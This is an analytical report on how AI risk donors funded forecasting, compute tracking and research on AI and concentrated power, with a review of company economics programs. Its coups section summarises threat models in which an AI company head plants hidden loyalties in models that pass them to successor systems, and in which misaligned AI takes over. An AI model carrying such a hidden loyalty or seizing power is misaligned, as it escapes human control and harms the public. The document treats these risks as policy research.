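Many of the panel's early forecasts were too low. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts by panelists and others with what happened. Benjamin Todd is a panelist and included his own mistakes. He chose the examples, but readers can check the outcomes.

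| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
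| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (survey of AI researchers, 2024) | about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most panelists'. He thinks he went wrong partly because in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate about halfway between the old and new trends. He also misjudged how test scores rise. When progress is exponential, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can quickly become a high one.

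The panel was still too cautious in spring 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that experts expected AI to complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate, by the end of the year. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported that a model had already reached 3.1 hours.

Nearly all of these errors stem from faster progress in the same AI models, so they are not independent, and counting them separately makes the forecasters look worse than they were. Most of the forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. But the panel made its forecasts after the tournament's AI questions had begun to show the same bias, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives an even later example. In summer 2026, top forecasters gave AI only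 a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and in September OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one.

Forecasting works much better on other subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions on four platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, although the researchers found systematic bias in some very important areas. A donor interested in elections or oil prices could reasonably rely on such forecasts.

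Todd found that the people closest to the technology forecast AI progress most accurately. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario *AI 2027*, by its authors' own estimate. This record supports funding deep research on AI instead of polling more forecasters, though one good scenario could be luck.

The panel's long-run views have changed less than the errors might suggest. The median expert still expects artificial general intelligence around 2050, if it arrives this century, and the median superforecaster expects it around 2047. The survey defines it as AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human workers. Donors now have reason to suspect that these dates are too late, although it is much easier for AI to do well on a test than to do whole jobs cheaply.

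### ForecastBench and machine forecasters

The institute also runs ForecastBench, a test of how well AI systems predict real events. Some questions come from datasets such as economic statistics and share prices. The rest come from Polymarket, where people bet real money, and from three platforms that AI risk donors have funded: Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The platforms have therefore been useful for developing machine forecasters, whether or not they directly influenced officials.

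*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) contrasted two predictions of when AI would match the best human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver had said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen had said one or two. Cowen was much closer. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and one ranked above them on questions from prediction platforms, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

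The comparison is weaker than it appears because the superforecasters last answered questions in 2024. The institute adjusts scores for question difficulty but warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) adds that many questions involve weather, sports or finance, where access to data is a large advantage, and that with many systems competing, one may pass the superforecasters by luck. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome.

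In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) raised a more basic problem, which is that forecasters on the platform questions see the current market price or community forecast before they answer. Of the hundreds of forecasters with enough results to test, 442 did worse than the number they were given, and none reliably beat it. A forecaster could score well by copying that number, but copying would not help with a donor's question that nobody else had forecast.

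Metaculus compares people and machines on the same new questions and hides the people's answers. Its score for a yes-or-no question that resolves yes is:

*100 × ln(machines' probability ÷ professionals' probability)*

A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The average was −20 in the second quarter of 2025, so the machines typically gave the correct answer about 18% less probability than the professionals did. Metaculus reported an average of −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives −0.26 for the summer, far too small a gap to distinguish from chance.

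AI forecasts that are nearly as accurate as human ones make forecasting much cheaper. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander describes paying $8 for an AI forecast that took five minutes, when a human team would have needed weeks and thousands of dollars. But donors often need a conditional forecast, such as how much a proposed law would reduce cyberattacks. In about 2025, the institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Even a good conditional forecast may not show whether the law itself affects attacks, because a government might pass it only after attacks had risen.

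### How Epoch AI measures compute

Chip companies rarely publish exact sales, so Epoch AI estimates them from financial reports and analysts' figures, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI then converts the total into H100 equivalents, a unit based on a common Nvidia chip. For example, if a company earned $12 billion from a $30,000 chip twice as fast as an H100, it sold about 400,000 chips, equivalent to 800,000 H100s.

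Researchers can estimate the compute behind a single model with another multiplication:

*training compute = number of chips × top speed of each × share of that speed achieved × time*

For example, 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations if they ran at 40% of that speed for 100 days. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶. If the chips actually ran at 30% of top speed, the estimate would be a third too high. But training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so that error equals only two months of growth. This makes compute trends fairly robust even when individual estimates are rough.

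The table shows Epoch's main recent figures on capacity and spending.

| What Epoch measured | Growth |
|---|---|
| Total capacity of AI chips since 2022 | 3.3 times a year |
| Capacity added each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times a year, down from about 6 times in 2023 |
| Capacity to run AI agents, over one year | 4.6 times, compared with 2.6 times for raw compute |
| Largest single data center, since August 2024 | Doubles every seven months |
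| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 times a year, compared with 3 times for OpenAI |

The first row comes from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The second and last rows come from Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* and *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Both doubling times can be right, because the nine-month figure is for new chips and the seven-month figure is for all chips in use.

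Epoch AI does not seem to have scored its past extrapolations systematically, but readers can check a few. In 2025 it reported that the performance of leading AI supercomputers was doubling every nine months. Its later data show the largest data center doubling every seven months. Over two years, the older trend gives about 6-fold growth and the newer one about 11-fold, so an estimate based on the older trend would have been roughly 40% too low. For total capacity, Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that raw compute grew 2.6 times in the latest year, so someone who had expected 3.3 times would have overestimated it by about 27%.

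Errors like these would move a projected date by only three to five months, whereas Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast now looks about 20 years late, mainly because of its assumption about algorithms. Epoch's trends are accurate as measurements and as short-run extrapolations. They don't show what AI will be able to do with the compute, and the agent figures in the table show how much raw compute can understate a change that matters to users.

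### The end of the Forecasting Fund

On February 25, 2026, Coefficient Giving announced in *Request for Proposals*, a call for AI tools to improve forecasting and reasoning, that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. The call had closed less than three weeks earlier. Coefficient Giving had planned to award $8 million to $10 million, and it promised to keep evaluating the proposals but expected to fund fewer of them.

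The fund became inactive on March 30. Coefficient Giving says it still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, including Navigating Transformative AI. Neither notice gives a reason for the closure, so the closure is weak evidence that the grants had failed. The change may still lead to better projects, because forecasting grants now have to compete with other ways of reducing risk from AI. Forecasting about elections or global health has no equally obvious source of funding.

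In its call for proposals, Coefficient Giving also sensibly asked for forecasts that could guide action. It warned that learning a candidate's chance of winning had risen from 45% to 60% would not tell most people what to do, and it preferred conditional forecasts, such as what emissions would be under a particular carbon tax. By that standard, a donor who has already decided to work on AI would get limited use from a probability of extinction by 2100, but could use an estimate of how much a safeguard would reduce the risk to help decide on a grant.

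### The dispute over what the money bought

In spring 2026 a former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that funders should stop supporting forecasting. He estimated that the movement had spent nearly $100 million on it with no results he could see, while other grants had moved hundreds of millions of hens out of cages or prevented about 200,000 deaths from malaria. He compared forecasting to blockchain, whose fans look for problems to solve with it, and suspected that effective altruists paid for forecasting because they enjoyed it. If forecasts were valuable, he added, donors would have paid more teams to answer important questions rather than build platforms.

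The complaint about platforms fits the grant record, since Metaculus, ARLIS and RAND all received millions to build or run them. Comparing forecasting with malaria nets is less fair, because hardly any policy research could meet that standard, including the sociology that donors might have funded instead.

The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive replied, and began by disclosing his position and his role as a co-founder. He said that most of the evidence of the institute's influence was confidential, but gave several examples:

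- The 2022 tournament helped inspire a call by Open Philanthropy for better tests of AI.
- Forecasts had informed AI companies' scaling policies, which set out the precautions they will take as their models become more capable.
- Coefficient Giving had commissioned research from the institute to inform its grants.
- Senior US national security officials had taken an interest in ForecastBench.

The call for better tests is the strongest example, because outsiders can check part of it. Tournament participants had predicted that AI would soon reach top scores on most existing tests. The institute also found that progress on those tests did not explain why people disagreed about AI's effects. Settling that disagreement would therefore require new tests. The published call cites the tournament, and the chief executive said he had been told that the tournament contributed to the decision. The forecasts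 were too low, but they were still useful because the decision depended only on their general direction.

The example of company policies is much harder to judge because outsiders don't know which rule changed. The institute had asked experts and superforecasters how AI might affect the risk of biological attacks and which safeguards would help. Its chief executive believed the work had affected important decisions but couldn't give details. One commenter thought the companies would probably have behaved the same way anyway, and worried that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk had made the policies worse. The chief executive replied that superforecasters and specialists mostly agreed about biological risks.

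He conceded that typical experts and superforecasters had underwhelmed him on AI progress, and that the field's impact was far from what he had hoped. He asked readers to compare the institute with think tanks and data providers such as Epoch, whose effects are also diffuse. The critic told him that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should assume they overrate it. That is good advice, but it applies to anyone defending their own field and doesn't refute the examples.

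The institute has shown its confidential case studies to its funders. An economist who runs a platform for predicting the results of social science research offered to describe private cases to an outside observer, who might be able to estimate how much money forecasts influence. An independent evaluator with access to both sides could interview the officials and grantmakers involved and publish a verdict without revealing the details. Until somebody does this, there is one partly documented case of judgmental forecasting changing a decision, and the public can't assess the other claims.

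Compute data has clearer potential uses. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, so officials need estimates of training compute to apply the law. People who write export controls can use figures on where chips end up. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. These examples show demand for such data, but they don't show that Epoch's estimates changed a rule.

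Open Philanthropy staff used compute estimates in the forecasts that helped justify its AI program, and Coefficient Giving made its largest grant to Epoch seven months after closing the Forecasting Fund. The funder evidently values the data, so the evidence of use is somewhat stronger for compute research than for judgmental forecasts. But a public record of specific grants that would have gone elsewhere without Epoch's work would be much better evidence.

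### A fair comparison with qualitative research

These results don't show that sociologists or anthropologists would have served donors better. Few of those researchers received money to answer the same questions, and qualitative researchers can make claims too vague to be proved wrong. A fair test would ask quantitative and qualitative researchers to advise on the same decision, with the same budget and deadline, and to write down their conclusions before anyone knew the outcome.

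Suppose a donor is considering a grant to help outside auditors examine AI companies. Forecasters could estimate the chance that three companies give auditors access within two years, with and without the grant. A sociologist could interview the companies' staff about who would have to approve access and what they fear. The sociologist would also have to make a checkable prediction, such as that legal departments will refuse unless the auditors accept limits on what they publish. Two years later, an evaluator who didn't know who made which prediction could score both.

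The donor could test the usefulness of forecasts and interview studies by randomly assigning each proposal to receive one, both or neither, and having grantmakers record their decisions before and after reading. If forecasts changed 10% of decisions and interviews changed 20%, the donor would need about 200 proposals in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. Machine forecasts would be affordable at that scale, but 200 interview studies would cost far more, so a smaller set of detailed cases may be more realistic. Evaluators would also have to judge whether the changed decisions were better, since a confidently written but mistaken report can also change a grantmaker's mind.

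The group that receives both may be the most interesting. The institute's chief executive thinks forecasts work best alongside detailed research that sets out the arguments, and Coefficient Giving saw potential in combining them with qualitative methods in its call for proposals. The expert panel already collects some qualitative material. Participants in its first three surveys wrote 1.7 million words of explanation, which a sociologist could use to study how people form their beliefs about AI and whose opinions they copy.

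## Whether donors' newer work on AI and power fills the gap

Since 2023 AI risk donors have paid for work on who would hold power in an economy run by AI, a question that growth models and forecasts mostly leave out. The best-known authors use research on oil states, taxation and coups, so donors are clearly funding work that draws on political economy. But these authors come mostly from AI safety and reason from scenarios much more than from evidence they gathered themselves.

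### Grants on AI and concentrated power

In 2024 the Future of Life Institute offered up to $4 million for projects to stop AI from concentrating power in a few hands. The institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* reports 13 awards. If the total stayed within the limit, the average award was at most about $308,000.

Some of these projects are close to political economy. The news organizations CalMatters and The Markup are tracking AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is investigating how AI developers gain political influence. Another team is building an index of how AI helps governments become more authoritarian, including in mature democracies. A review of mass surveillance laws uses expert interviews. Other projects are technical or predictive, such as Formation Research's work modeling the probability that AI will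 lock existing power structures in place.

The call discouraged proposals that dismissed the rapid growth of AI's abilities or the need for advanced AI to be safe. Sociologists who took transformative AI seriously could still have applied. The Future of Life Institute's *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI* offers up to $5 million more, but for public education and organizing.

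In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $15.4 million, or 45% of the round, for applicants whose work aimed at fairness, freedom or both. That figure overstates the money for research on power, because an applicant could aim at fairness while doing technical work. According to Granted AI, the fund offered $10 million to $20 million in its 2026 main track and ran separate rounds for freedom and fairness.

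| Donor | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Projects on AI and concentrated power | up to $4 million |
| Future of Life Institute | Public education and organizing on AI | up to $5 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | Applicants aiming at fairness, freedom or both | $15.4 million |
| Transformative AI Fund, 2026 | All its areas, including governance after advanced AI | about $1 million to start |

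The money behind the three most influential works on the subject is harder to trace. All three appeared between January and April 2025, and none is named in the grants described so far. They are linked to donors through their authors' organizations. One co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Deger Turan, listed an affiliation with Metaculus, which Open Philanthropy funded, and also helped choose grants for Tallinn, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). The report on AI-enabled coups came from Forethought, whose predecessor also received Open Philanthropy money.

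### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any AI system rebelling. People influence large institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also because the institutions can't run without them. A government that needs its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army has reasons to keep them healthy and fairly content, even if it never holds an election. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate this dependence because nobody has ever lived without it.

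AI could end institutions' dependence on people through ordinary competition. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments may outperform one that waits for a manager's approval. A country may feel safer if it automates its army. Payments for labor have made up about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI takes over the work, people earn and spend less, and companies have less reason to make what people want.

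Governments would then collect more of their revenue from AI companies and less from workers. They could also use AI to replace police officers and soldiers, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. Destructive ideologies have tended to disappear along with the communities they ruined, but AI systems could keep spreading one after it stopped benefiting anyone.

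Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would only shift the burden to the state. Citizens who have some leverage over the government because they fund it would instead depend on it for their income, which would give it leverage over them. A country could also hand less over to AI, but its economy might then fall behind those of countries that handed over more.

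In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have little say in decisions. In the worse one, businesses run by AI outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities, which could end in human extinction. Total output might grow quickly in both cases, so a donor watching the growth rate could mistake either for success. Each AI system might also be doing exactly what its user asked, and then the technical safety research that donors mostly fund would not prevent either outcome.

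### The intelligence curse and oil states

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, focus on the incentives of governments and companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government spends $100,000 on a child's education, which raises the child's lifetime earnings by $500,000. If taxes take 30% of the increase, the government gets back $150,000. If AI reduces the increase to $200,000, the government gets back only $60,000, and a ruler who cared only about revenue would close the school. Drago and Laine argue that the government would have no financial reason to pay human teachers, even if parents still wanted them.

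Drago and Laine compare this future to rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing their citizens. Many economists and political scientists think such income can lead to worse government and slower growth, a pattern they call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect. Oil runs out while AI keeps improving, so oil's owners have some reason to prepare their people for other work. An oil state also needs people to staff its army and ministries.

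The comparison gives researchers something to measure, but Drago and Laine's proposed measure has a serious flaw. They suggest tracking the share of government revenue that comes from companies that make or use AI, and say the curse is taking hold when revenue looks more like a resource state's. Among their own examples, Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining. Norway's oil fund is worth over $300,000 per citizen, while about 73.5% of Congolese people live on less than $2.15 a day. The revenue shares are almost the same, so something else must account for most of the difference between the two countries.

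### Why some oil states look after their people

Drago and Laine describe research that offers two possible explanations for why oil harmed some countries and not others. One is the quality of government before the oil was found. Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy for decades and had a competent civil service.

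The other is fear of revolt. Eibl and Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year. Both were very poor around 1970, and each then had a single ruler for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think that rulers spend oil money on the population when they face a serious threat of popular revolt, and otherwise keep most of it for themselves and their allies.

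Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect anyone from an AI-rich dictatorship. A ruler who buys peace can return to repression later, and AI surveillance and armed drones could make revolt hopeless. Their doubt is a reasonable inference from Eibl and Hertog's theory, because if rulers are generous out of fear of the population, removing that fear should make them less generous.

Researchers disagree about whether oil is a political "curse." The political scientist Michael Ross concluded in a 2015 review that oil tends to keep authoritarian governments in power longer and to increase some kinds of corruption. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed individual countries over many decades, found in 2011 that oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Part of the disagreement is about cause and effect, since a country may depend on oil because its bad government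 deters other business. A commenter on a forum post introducing *The Intelligence Curse* rejected the standard account of the resource curse altogether.

The United States, one of the countries that lead in AI, had elections, courts and a free press long before it had AI companies, which makes it more like Norway than Equatorial Guinea. Masi and Ricciuti's result is therefore more reassuring for existing democracies than Drago and Laine allow, although they warn that few states match Norway's institutions and that freedom has declined worldwide for 19 years in a row. But every oil state has still needed its people. Norway still raises about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil. Research on these states can't show what happens when a government no longer depends on its citizens.

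### How ordinary people gained political power

Kulveit and colleagues also rely on research about why states began to serve the people they ruled. They cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that European rulers needed money and soldiers for war and had to bargain with the people who could supply them. Over time, these bargains helped produce parliaments and public services.

Tilly's history also includes Russia, whose rulers needed peasants' labor as badly as any government did and obtained it for centuries through serfdom. Plantation owners in the Americas depended on enslaved workers, who had no vote. Being needed gives people leverage only if they can withhold what others need, which usually requires some freedom to leave or organize.

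Kulveit and colleagues also present mass education as a response to the state's dependence on its citizens, and cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan. But she argues that governments in Europe and Latin America expanded primary schooling after episodes of mass violence, largely to teach obedience and prevent another rebellion. If she is right, the need for skilled workers mattered less than *Gradual Disempowerment* implies.

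Fear is also central to Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of democracy. In their account, rulers who face a possible revolution can promise to share their wealth, but people know the rulers may break that promise once the crowds go home. Extending the vote makes the promise more believable. Kulveit and colleagues mention South Korea as a country where investment in education helped bring democracy. Its history fits both accounts, because its population was increasingly well educated and huge protests in 1987 forced the military government to allow a direct presidential election.

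This research supports the conclusion of *Gradual Disempowerment* better than it supports the paper's reasoning. AI could weaken the source of people's power whether they gained it through taxes, strikes, military service or the threat of revolt. But each explanation implies a different warning sign for donors to watch. If taxes matter most, the sign is a change in government revenue, which may come slowly. If the threat of revolt matters most, the automation of police and armies is a more urgent concern, and it could happen while most people still have jobs.

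Institutions may also outlast the conditions that created them. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work, and many receive more from the government than they pay in tax. But they vote in large numbers, and politicians who cut pensions tend to lose support. The comparison is imperfect because the government still needs everyone else, but it does show that a group can keep political power for decades after the economy stops depending on its labor.

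### Coups with fewer accomplices

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, study a faster route to concentrated power. Even dictators need other people's cooperation, and AI could reduce the number of people they need. Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person.
- The head of an AI company could give its systems a hidden loyalty, which they would pass on to later systems that they help to build.
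- A few executives or officials could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it for hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

A coup that needs fewer accomplices is more likely to stay secret, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a coup needs 20 officers, each of whom independently has a 10% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If AI cuts the number of officers needed to two, the chance of secrecy rises to 81%.

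The authors had good social science to draw on here. Episode 46 of the podcast *AXRP* (2025), an interview with Davidson about the report, opens with how people stage coups without AI. The report cites Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), which drew on long interviews with people who took part in coups in Ghana. Singh found that soldiers tend to join the side they expect to win, so plotters try to make their success look inevitable, for example by seizing a radio station. AI soldiers wouldn't need convincing, which would remove an obstacle that has defeated many coups.

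The report also relies on the kinds of numbers that AI risk donors were already buying. To estimate how many AI workers a company could run in 2030, Davidson and colleagues divide Epoch AI's projection of the largest company's compute by Carlsmith's range for the human brain:

*10²³ operations a second ÷ 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ per brain = 1 million to 10 billion workers*

This assumes that AI uses compute as efficiently as a brain. The argument about coups doesn't depend on such a precise-looking input, since even the low end would be more than enough to staff a government ministry.

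The recommendations are unusually concrete. For instance, governments should buy military AI from several suppliers, and no single person should direct enough of it to stage a coup. Companies should audit their models for secret loyalties and have security strong enough to stop even senior executives from inserting them. Officials can act on this advice without knowing how likely a coup is.

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about the report, argued that someone attempting such a coup would have to trust AI systems with enormous power and couldn't easily use other people to check them. That would make it easier for misaligned systems to take over instead. Davidson and colleagues allow for this possibility. This risk gives donors who care only about losing control of AI a reason to fund work on human coups as well.

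### Political economy or an old method

The case for calling this work political economy rests on the questions it addresses and the sources it cites. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues ask how dependence on citizens shapes governments, and Davidson and colleagues cite standard datasets and books on coups. *Gradual Disempowerment* also calls for work by economists, political scientists, sociologists and anthropologists, and says that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process it describes.

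The authors' backgrounds suggest more continuity with the donors' earlier choices. Davidson has a degree in physics and philosophy, according to Forethought's *Tom Davidson*. Davidson wrote Open Philanthropy's report on explosive growth and is on Epoch AI's board. Of the 20 pieces Forethought lists under Davidson's name since March 2025, about a dozen are on how fast AI or the economy could grow, and one has "coups" in its title. *Gradual Disempowerment* has six authors, two of whom, David Krueger and David Duvenaud, are professors who work on machine learning. None of the six lists a political science or sociology department as an affiliation.

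Duvenaud also commented on an early draft of *The Intelligence Curse*, which links to the other two works, and the coups report cites one of Drago's earlier essays. Drago and Laine did ask several people, including Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI, to check their economics and political economy. Still, similar conclusions in three works from such a small group are weaker evidence than similar conclusions in three independent studies would be.

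| Work | Evidence from social science | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Published research on states, taxation and culture | Argument from assumed AI abilities |
| *The Intelligence Curse* | Other scholars' comparisons of oil states | Analogy and scenario |
| *AI-Enabled Coups* | Other scholars' coup data and interviews | Scenarios and compute estimates |
| Future of Life Institute's projects | Lobbying records, reporting, expert interviews | Mixed |

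The three 2025 works assume that AI can do most work better than people and trace the consequences, as growth theorists do. The Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that works on how to share AI's economic gains, has taken a similar approach in its economic scenarios. Such work can help a government prepare, but it offers no way to tell how likely each scenario is. The interviews and country studies behind the 2025 works are real social science, but other funders paid for nearly all of that research, often long ago.

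*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes the most detailed criticism of this method. Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, calls scenarios like *Gradual Disempowerment* "insufficiently sociologically specified". In his view, they include the feedback that makes each problem worse but omit the feedback that might slow it, especially organized resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. Jedlička expects the professionals whom AI displaces to be better organized than most earlier victims of automation. He also imagines an opposing bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose jobs depend on the industry and who defend it in politics.

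The scenario's lack of conflict is a weakness because it makes events look smoother than they would be. But Jedlička goes too far in saying that people appear in it as onlookers, since Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and explain why AI policing might defeat it. They also devote a section to taxes, limits on AI's autonomy and stronger democratic procedures. Moreover, the machine breakers lost, so resistance doesn't guarantee a better outcome. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably answer that countries where resistance succeeds may fall behind those where it fails.

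Jedlička expects countries to take different paths, with the European Union cushioning job losses and China's government controlling how companies deploy AI. That prediction could be tested, but his paper, too, is a theoretical argument that uses history for illustration and contains no fieldwork.

University economists have also relied on scenarios. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025), an Oxford discussion paper from the same month as *Gradual Disempowerment*, considers a small chance that human-level AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho presents it as an essay about one extreme possibility. No country yet exists where AI does all the work, so researchers can't interview its citizens and have to rely partly on scenarios.

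Much of the argument is about the present, though, and researchers could study it now. They could interview finance officials in oil states about why governments keep or cut school budgets, or follow a police force as it automates surveillance and record which decisions officers stop questioning. They could also compare how legislators treat large AI companies and other large employers in the same district. Acemoglu and Johnson's claim that companies can choose AI that assists workers is worth studying in similar ways, since Drago and Laine base part of their remedy on the same idea.

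The new work therefore fills the gap in subject matter much better than the gap in methods. The 2025 works raise the possibility that people become rich and powerless at the same time, which a donor who read only growth models in 2021 could have missed. But they provide little evidence about how quickly institutions change or which groups will fight back.

### What the 2026 programs could pay for

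EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund to replace its Long-Term Future Fund. The new fund's primary focus includes "post-AGI governance", meaning how societies should govern themselves once AI matches people at most work. Its staff want to take applications from anyone, partly to find projects that no funder has thought to request. This suits social scientists whose questions aren't on a funder's existing list. Loïc Watine, one of the people behind the fund, was previously chief research and policy officer at Innovations for Poverty Action, which is known for randomized trials in poor countries.

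The fund's grants will usually be below $150,000, and it expects to make few above $300,000. That could pay for a pilot study or several months of interviews, but probably not for two years of research inside a government ministry or an AI company. Its starting budget of about $1 million would cover only six or seven grants of $150,000, across technical safety, governance and everything else it supports.

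Coefficient Giving could pay for longer studies. *Request for Proposals* describes a governance call, open to academics, that offered between $200,000 and $2 million a year for one or two years. Even $200,000 a year would probably support a researcher doing fieldwork full time. The call closed in January 2026, but in a notice reproduced by Granted AI, the staff say they expect their governance grants to keep growing during the year.

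The Transformative AI Fund has promised its first quarterly report, with a breakdown of grants by subject, before the end of 2026. The examples the fund publishes should show whether work on governance after advanced AI now includes fieldwork or still consists mostly of scenarios.

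## Whether AI companies' economic research repeats or corrects the pattern

In July 2026 Anthropic committed $200 million to outside research on how society could prepare for AI's economic effects, more than 300 times the roughly $611,000 that AI risk donors had set aside for economists studying transformative AI. AI companies also employ economists and, unlike donors, have records of how people use AI. Their research has added a lot of evidence on jobs and a little of the qualitative work that donors neglected. But the companies control the data, and few of their projects examine how the companies decide what to build and when to release it.

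### Whom the companies hire and fund

Anthropic (2025) launched its Economic Futures Program with small grants for empirical work that researchers could finish within six months. It called the program multidisciplinary but encouraged "economists with strong quantitative research backgrounds" to apply.

By contrast, Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) sets a minimum of $1 million per project for its $200 million fund, partly because the company had found it hard to manage many small grants. At the usual $5 million to $30 million each, the fund would pay for 7 to 40 projects. The five priorities are AI in the workplace, retraining, income support, ways to give workers a stake in AI's gains, and public investment such as guaranteed jobs. Anthropic wants large randomized trials and ambitious pilots, and suggests an experiment comparing workplace AI that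 workers helped to design with AI that managers introduced on their own.

A sociologist could contribute a lot to that experiment but would struggle to get funding for a smaller study. Fieldwork in a single company would probably cost too little to qualify, so an anthropologist would have to join a larger trial or persuade a university to combine several studies into one proposal.

| Program | Money | Applicants sought |
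|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Economic Futures awards, 2025 | $10,000–$50,000 each, plus $5,000 in credits for using its AI | Academic economists, data scientists, doctoral students |
| Anthropic's research fund, 2026 | $200 million in total | Universities, research institutes, nonprofits that run field experiments |
| OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange, 2026 | $25,000 per project, plus $7,500 a month for an assistant | Researchers with publications or unusual data on the subject |
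| Google's Digital Futures Project, 2023 | $20 million in total | Think tanks and universities |

The known members of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council are economists. Enterprise AI World lists Tyler Cowen, Oeindrila Dube and John Horton, and the University of Richmond's *More About Anton Korinek* adds Korinek, whose work AI risk donors had supported with small grants. Korinek is the first author of the technical report behind Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a model of the American economy in 2030. The model treats jobs as bundles of tasks, as labor economists do, but it also allows for growth faster than any in history. In the scenarios with such growth, society becomes much richer while knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer. If AI only doubles normal growth, unemployment stays within its historical range.

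Companies also pay salaries that few donors could match for long. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Economist, Economic Research* offers $275,000 to $370,000 a year. Employing two such economists for a year would cost about as much as all the donors' dedicated grants for the economics of transformative AI.

OpenAI's economists once worked on its AGI Readiness team, which was meant to prepare for very capable AI. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its economists under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. In June 2026, OpenAI invited outside researchers to join its Economic Research Exchange (OpenAI, 2026). Projects can last from two months to a year, so their value ranges from $40,000 to $115,000.

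The first group has 14 projects, which puts its cost at roughly $0.6 million to $1.6 million. Most of the researchers OpenAI lists are economists, including Anders Humlum, whose Danish study cast doubt on the claim that AI had cut jobs for young workers, and Edward Miguel, who worked on the Kenyan deworming trial. Exceptions include Valentina González-Rostani, a political scientist, and Balázs Kovács, who studies organizations at Yale. According to Enterprise DNA (2026), OpenAI invited research in fields including labor economics, productivity, education, entrepreneurship, inequality and regional economics.

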